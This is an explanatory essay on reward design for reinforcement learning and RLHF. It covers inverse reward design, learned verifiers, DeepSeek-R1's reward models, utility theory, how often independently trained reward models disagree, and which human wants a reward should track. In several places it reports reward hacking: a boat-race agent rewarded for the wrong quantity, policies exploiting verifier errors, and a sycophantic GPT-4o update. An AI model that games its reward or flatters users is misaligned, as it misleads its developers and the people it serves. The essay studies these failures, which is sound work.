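In the Allais paradox, people commonly make two choices between gambles that can't both maximise expected value, whatever values are assigned to the outcomes. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) cite the paradox as the reason a reward can't express some risk-sensitive goals. They ask designers to recognise what they give up by writing a goal as one number, and to consider alternatives such as explicit constraints, but they don't reject rewards.

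Completeness assumes that people can compare any two options, even if only to judge them equally good. This assumption matters when developers collect preferences, because being unable to compare two options differs from being indifferent between them. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues discarded every "can't tell" response, but their reward model still scored the clips that raters couldn't compare.

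*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) finds that representing some preferences that are rational by its standard takes both a reward and a second signal that multiplies rewards. It also notes that the reward hypothesis is trivially true if the goal is only to follow a particular fixed policy that needs no memory and involves no chance, because the designer can give a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other.

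These results apply to both learned and written rewards, but they concern only whether a suitable reward exists. The goal of finishing a boat race quickly seems to satisfy all five conditions, but the researchers still chose the wrong quantity to reward.

### A written reward as evidence

If designers often write the wrong reward, a robot could treat the reward as a clue to what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes this for cases where the designer wrote the reward with particular surroundings in mind. In its example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She writes a reward that works well on test maps of dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which her reward doesn't penalise because she never thought of it.

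The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. If w* stands for the weights Alice really places on each feature and w̃ for the weights she wrote down, then

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}[\,w^{*}\!\cdot\phi\mid \tilde w\,]\big)$$

Here φ counts the features of a path, such as steps on grass. The expectation is the true value of the paths a robot would take in training under the written weights, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer plausible values of w* from w̃.

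Suppose one candidate for w* gives lava a weight of 0 and another gives it −10. No training path touches lava, so Alice's written reward is equally likely under both candidates, and the robot can't use it to choose between them. The robot then plans for the worst plausible case and goes around the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that took its written reward literally with one that treated the reward as evidence of the designer's goal. The training maps were grid worlds of 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps had lava on 5% of the squares. The literal robot drove into lava more often, even in a harder version where the designer had no label for lava and the robot saw only 50 raw measurements per square. Both robots did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that had learned only dirt, grass and target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could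 mistake lava for the target. The other robot had to infer the designer's goal from terrain that the classifier had already sorted into those three types, which made it harder to work out how uncertain the reward was.

A program stood in for Alice in these experiments, so the experiments don't show how well the assumption describes real designers. The assumption also treats a designer's errors as unsystematic, much as a simple reward model treats raters' errors. A robot that avoids everything new would also avoid something good, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would need to ask the designer more questions.

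Two follow-up papers refined the idea. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines them as evidence about a single goal. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward may be one the designer could not have written down.

A reward formula and a preference comparison can both be seen as something a person did in a particular setting, and each leaves part of the goal undetermined. Skalse and colleagues' theorem shows that even knowing the exact total reward for every run does not fully determine the reward function. Inverse reward design goes further and treats those totals as uncertain outside the setting for which the designer chose the formula.

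### Learned verifiers, rubrics and combined rewards

Many current rewards are partly specified by people and partly learned. An exact-match check would reject "one half" when the reference answer is 0.5, so a developer may ask a language model whether the two agree. The appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* includes a prompt for DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether a new answer is accurate, given the question and a reference answer. People have fixed the right answer in advance, but the model can still misjudge whether a response matches it.

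Small error rates matter most on hard questions. Suppose a learned verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones.

| Share of the policy's answers that are correct | Share of rewarded answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 2% | 84% |

On the hardest questions, most of the reward goes to wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and training leads the model to produce more of them. A developer who checked the verifier only on easy questions would hardly notice the problem.

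Rubrics require more judgment from the grader. A rubric for the goldfish poem might ask for eight lines, a hopeful ending and language that suits six-year-olds. A program can count the lines, but a language model has to judge the other two criteria, and its judgment of what suits a child is a prediction of what people would say. Written criteria make it easier to see what a policy is earning points for, but the grader can still make errors, and the rubric may leave out what the teacher cares about most.

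For the final version of R1, Guo and colleagues kept the rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and used two reward models for general requests, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers labelled by DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomised, and the team kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also made preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall. Guo and colleagues say these reward models capture human preferences, but the helpfulness labels came directly from another language model, following a written prompt that asked for helpful, relevant and concise answers.

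The team also limited how long the policy trained against these models. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, but the preference-based rewards applied only in the final 400, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. During that stage, the model's score on AIME rose slightly, from 78.1% to 79.8%, while its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares chatbots' answers, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. The team had labelled its helpfulness data with a prompt in Arena-Hard's format, so some of that gain may only reflect the policy learning to score well under this style of grading.

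## Whether a reward model can be a canonical measure of what is wanted

DeepSeek limited how long it trained a policy against its preference-based rewards. Such a limit would be unnecessary if the reward model measured what people want as reliably as a thermometer measures temperature.

A measure of what people want is *canonical* if it passes three tests: it is unique up to stated changes of scale, different sound procedures arrive at it, and there is reason to give it authority over conduct. Temperature measurement passes the first two. Fahrenheit and Celsius differ only in their zero point and the size of a degree, and mercury and electronic thermometers give the same reading in the same room although they work on different principles. But a reading can't establish that the room ought to be at 70 degrees, so letting it control the heater requires a further reason.

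### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem delivers

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet their four conditions (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) has a unique scale of value in this sense. Suppose a patient asks for the right dose of a drug and could receive any of three answers:

- A gives the right dose in clear prose.
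- B gives the right dose but contains a typo.
- C gives a dangerous dose.

She prefers A to B and B to C. She can choose either B for certain or a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. She takes the gamble if p is 1 and refuses it if p is 0. By continuity, she is indifferent at some p in between. Because C could kill her, that p might be 0.9999. If we set A's utility to 1 and C's to 0, B's utility is then 0.9999.

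Independence lets us replace B with its matching gamble inside any larger gamble without changing her preferences, so every gamble reduces to some overall chance of A against C. Completeness and transitivity put all the options in a single order. She then chooses as if she were maximising her average utility u, and the only other scales that represent her choices in this way are

$$u'(x)=a\,u(x)+b,\qquad a>0$$

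This is the same freedom as between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

Training treats a reward model's score as a utility of this kind, because a policy answers partly at random and the objective averages the score over its answers. Suppose 99% of raters prefer the clear answer (A) to the one with the typo (B), and 99% prefer B to the dangerous dose (C). The Bradley-Terry scores are then 9.2, 4.6 and 0, so B is halfway between the other two. Without the KL penalty, a policy that gave C half the time and A otherwise would earn the same average score as one that always gave B. The patient, however, would accept only a one in 10,000 risk of C to avoid the typo. Nearly all the raters chose correctly, but their choices don't show what risks they would accept.

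Fitting a network to comparisons doesn't establish the four conditions either. The procedure returns scores for any record of choices, even one where A is chosen over B, B over C, and C over A, so the scores are no evidence of transitivity. Continuity and independence concern choices between gambles, and a rater comparing two poems isn't choosing between gambles. If the interface makes her pick a poem, her pick doesn't show whether she could rank them, so it isn't evidence of completeness.

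Lambert and colleagues say that the theorem gives designers "license" to build reward functions in theory, but that its assumptions are doubtful for RLHF. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert claims that essentially none of the conditions hold there, because preferences drift, depend on framing, can be intransitive when the options are complex, and have many dimensions. The last reason is the weakest, since someone who cares about both accuracy and tone can meet all four conditions if she trades one against the other consistently.

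### Options that people cannot rank

It is also doubtful whether people *ought* to meet the conditions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better without thinking them equally good. If she thought them equally good, an extra $100 with either option would settle the choice, and it probably wouldn't.

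Defenders of completeness reply that an agent with such gaps can lose money. Suppose a worker can't rank job A against job B, even if A paid $100 less. She might swap A for B, then swap B for the lower-paid version of A, and end up $100 poorer. But as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, drawing on work by Thornley, she can avoid this without ranking the two jobs, by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. A reward model, however, gives each job a number, and one number will almost always be higher. A career adviser trained hard to maximize those numbers would push everyone in her position towards the same job.

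Even if everyone met the four conditions, there would be no unique scale for a group. John Harsanyi proved that if every person and the AI system have utilities of this kind and share the same beliefs about the facts, and the system never goes against a unanimous preference, then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. But each person's scale has an arbitrary unit. If a change raises one user's utility by 1 and lowers another's by 1, doubling all of the second user's utilities turns a tie into a loss. Harsanyi proposed equal weights, arguing that people would choose them if they didn't know whose place they would occupy. This is a moral argument, and equal weights still require a way to compare one person's unit with another's.

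### Assumptions from economics and control theory

RLHF combines ideas that were developed for different problems. Lambert and colleagues trace the idea of weighing goods by their probability to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, and the idea of measuring all of life on one scale to Jeremy Bentham. The methods for maximising a total reward came later, from control theory, where the goal might be to minimise a machine's energy use. Energy is measurable, and such a problem usually has a definite best solution.

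The paper lists four explicit assumptions in this literature, such as that all preferences can be quantified, and six *presumptions*, habits of practice that people rarely state. One presumption is that changes in users' preferences don't make a reward function less suitable as a target. Another is that a reward model contains only the preferences in the data collected for it. The experiments that traced reward models' biases to Llama and Gemma have since contradicted that presumption.

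Success in games and robotics is weak support for using a learned reward as a measure of human values, because the guarantees for the methods used there assume a fixed reward that somebody has written down. An assumption's origin doesn't show that it is false, though, and methods from control theory may still work well on language.

### How far independently built reward models agree

If reward models measure one thing, those built by equally good procedures should agree, as different thermometers do. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to a short answer about who created Superman. Because the models' zero points may differ, checking whether they rank several answers alike is more informative than comparing their scores for one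 answer.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, did this with much more control. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the sample of text it sees. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the largest models averaged 69.2% accuracy on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. A developer comparing them by held-out accuracy, the usual standard, would have little reason to prefer one to another.

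Two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best, at every model size, both for helpfulness and for summaries of Reddit posts. Random picks would have disagreed about 94% of the time, so the models' rankings had a good deal in common. Disagreement may also matter little when the best few answers are about equally good, but the answers a model scored highest got much lower scores from models from other pretraining runs. Training a policy to summarise the posts made the reward models' rankings diverge further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

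These reward models had at most 3 billion parameters. Larger ones might agree more, but the gap between a model's own score and the others' scores didn't disappear as size increased.

Changing the data has a similar effect. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Anthropic trained two reward models on separate halves of the comparisons. Training a policy against one model raised the policy's score under both, but the two scores grew apart as the policy moved further from its starting point. Both models had the same pretraining data, so the experiment probably understates how far independent models would diverge.

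Changing the instructions to raters can matter much more, as with Anthropic's separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness. These models arguably measured two different things, but "what is wanted" covers both, so a developer can't use that phrase to decide which model to use or how to combine them.

Agreement among reward models wouldn't be enough by itself either. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models beat single models, but assistants trained against them still overused formulaic answers. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too wordy when it was for quality. The members of each ensemble shared the errors behind these problems, so they could agree on a score and all be wrong.

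### Which wants should count

Even if developers solved these problems and produced one stable score for what raters choose, they would still need a reason to let it guide a chatbot's conduct. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system might follow. For example, a man with gambling debts might ask a chatbot for a betting plan to win the money back.

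| What the chatbot follows | What it might do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Write the plan | Literal obedience can defeat the purpose of a request |
| Expressed intentions | Look for a plan that could really recover the money | Intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Help him bet, as he does most nights | People choose things that hurt them |
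| Informed preferences | Offer what he would want if he understood the odds, perhaps a repayment plan | A well-informed person can still have harmful aims |
| Interests | Direct him to help with debt and gambling | What benefits one person can wrong another |
| Values | Also consider his family, whose savings he would be risking | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

A rater's click is closest to a revealed preference, but the rater is usually judging an answer to someone else's question under the developer's instructions. Gabriel also objects to relying on revealed preferences because people have preferences about how others live, and a system that simply counted these could restrict other people's freedom. He adds that people adapt to deprivation and may ask for less than they deserve. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an "emerging consensus"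 that revealed preferences are not enough.

Preferences still have serious defenders, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) counts the computer scientist Stuart Russell among them. The best version of the view relies on informed preferences, which are what a person would want with better information and clearer reasoning. It leaves the final say to the person affected, whereas an appeal to the gambler's interests lets someone else decide what is good for him. It also gives developers a reason to inform raters better before they choose.

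Nobody observes informed preferences directly, so a developer has to filter the choices people make, and Gabriel notes that the method then no longer rests on observation alone. Better information also doesn't help when a person's values change. Someone who practises an art form in order to appreciate it may end up with different tastes, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that neither the old preferences nor the new ones need be better informed. In both cases the developer must also judge which preferences should count. Informed preferences can still be a useful guide, but they can't be the only source of a score's authority.

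Gabriel favours principles that combine several of the targets, such as following a person's directions unless this would harm others. He thinks developers need a fair way to choose principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept, and that they don't have to find the true moral theory first. He and Geoff Keeling describe alignment as "the fair treatment of claims" in the title of a 2025 paper, which *Positive Alignment* (2026) cites.

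### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. An AI tutor and an AI legal adviser would then follow different standards, and neither would simply maximise the satisfaction of its user's preferences.

They argue that RLHF already works this way, despite its name. OpenAI asked raters which answer was more truthful or helpful, rather than which one they would enjoy. The raters' choices were evidence about how to apply a standard, so their authority depended on that standard. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but this would be poor evidence about whether a chatbot should do so, because a fair rule might give copyright holders a veto.

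On this view, a single score can be good enough for a narrow task. People planning a trip or checking mathematics homework usually know how to weigh time against comfort, or correctness against length. Problems arise when a system adds up scores across tasks. If poems tend to score higher than answers about tax, the system could raise its total by steering users from tax to poetry.

For a general assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an ideal that includes admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, leaving hard choices to the user and refusing to harm others. They say society will have to settle the details. A standard people have agreed on gives them a better reason to accept the result than a count of preferences does, but agreement is hard to reach. The people affected may include the gambler's family as well as the gambler, and they may disagree about what a good assistant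 does. Developers would also still need a way to apply the standard to millions of answers, and they might well use a reward model to do it.

### The claim that it is only an instrument

Many practitioners claim much less for reward models. Lambert observes in *The Nature of Preferences* that RLHF research mostly aims to improve performance on specific skills and rarely measures how closely a model matches specific values. Lambert and colleagues use the term "reward model" because it describes a target for optimisation without implying an accurate picture of human values.

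A reward model can be a useful instrument even if it fails every test for a canonical measure, as long as developers check the policy trained with it. That check is easy enough in mathematics. With open-ended advice, developers often check the policy by asking people which answers they prefer, which largely repeats the measurement behind the reward model. The sycophantic GPT-4o update looked useful when checked this way. A developer who calls a reward model useful therefore has to say what it is useful for and measure that separately.

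### When a convention would be good enough

The strongest defence is that a reward model, besides being useful, might have authority as a convention. A convention can have authority without being uniquely correct. A speed limit of 28 miles an hour might suit a street just as well as 30, but drivers still have good reason to obey the posted limit of 30. Lambert calls the pairwise comparison itself "a convention, not a law", since developers could use thumbs-up ratings or written criticism instead.

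Some features of a reward model can clearly be set by convention. Nothing important depends on the zero point for a single prompt, and a developer can offset a change of unit by adjusting the KL penalty. Other choices leave some people worse off, such as low-income students when a chatbot doesn't mention the Pell Grant. A convention for making those choices would have to meet several conditions.

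If several reward models pass the same checks, the people affected should find the differences between the resulting policies acceptable. A developer could test this by training several policies, each against a reward model from a different seed, and asking people to judge the cases where the policies diverge. People would accept two different poems about a goldfish but not two different doses of a drug.

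*Labels can measure preferences.* According to Ghafouri and colleagues, it is reasonable to read raters' answers as preferences only if the raters understand the question in the same way, hold fairly stable views, and use an interface that doesn't distort their answers.

*Training stays within the range where the score is accurate.* A reward model's score becomes less accurate as a policy is trained to increase it, so the convention would have to include a limit on training and checks that don't use the score. Disagreement between reward models can help to set the limit. In a simulation by Banerjee and colleagues with three possible answers, a policy that ignored uncertainty had a 39% chance of doing worse than random choice, and one that allowed for it had a 0.15% chance. The simulation assumed independent errors of known size, so the result doesn't apply to errors that all the models share.

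Outsiders can inspect a canonical measure, as drivers can read a speed limit. With reward models, the labelling instructions normally stay inside the company, according to Lambert, and contracts often stop developers from releasing the data. Lambert and colleagues add that outsiders can probe a closed chatbot for faults but not a private reward model, which its developer may reuse to train the next system.

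*Those affected can get it changed.* Residents who think a limit is too high can complain to the council that set it. Raters supply choices but usually have no say in the instructions or in how much each group's choices count. Most users have no say in either.

A developer of a homework tutor could probably meet all of these conditions by publishing the marking standard, checking answers independently and letting teachers challenge the results. For a general chatbot, meeting the first three conditions would take a lot of testing, and outsiders can't verify the results while the instructions and reward model remain private.
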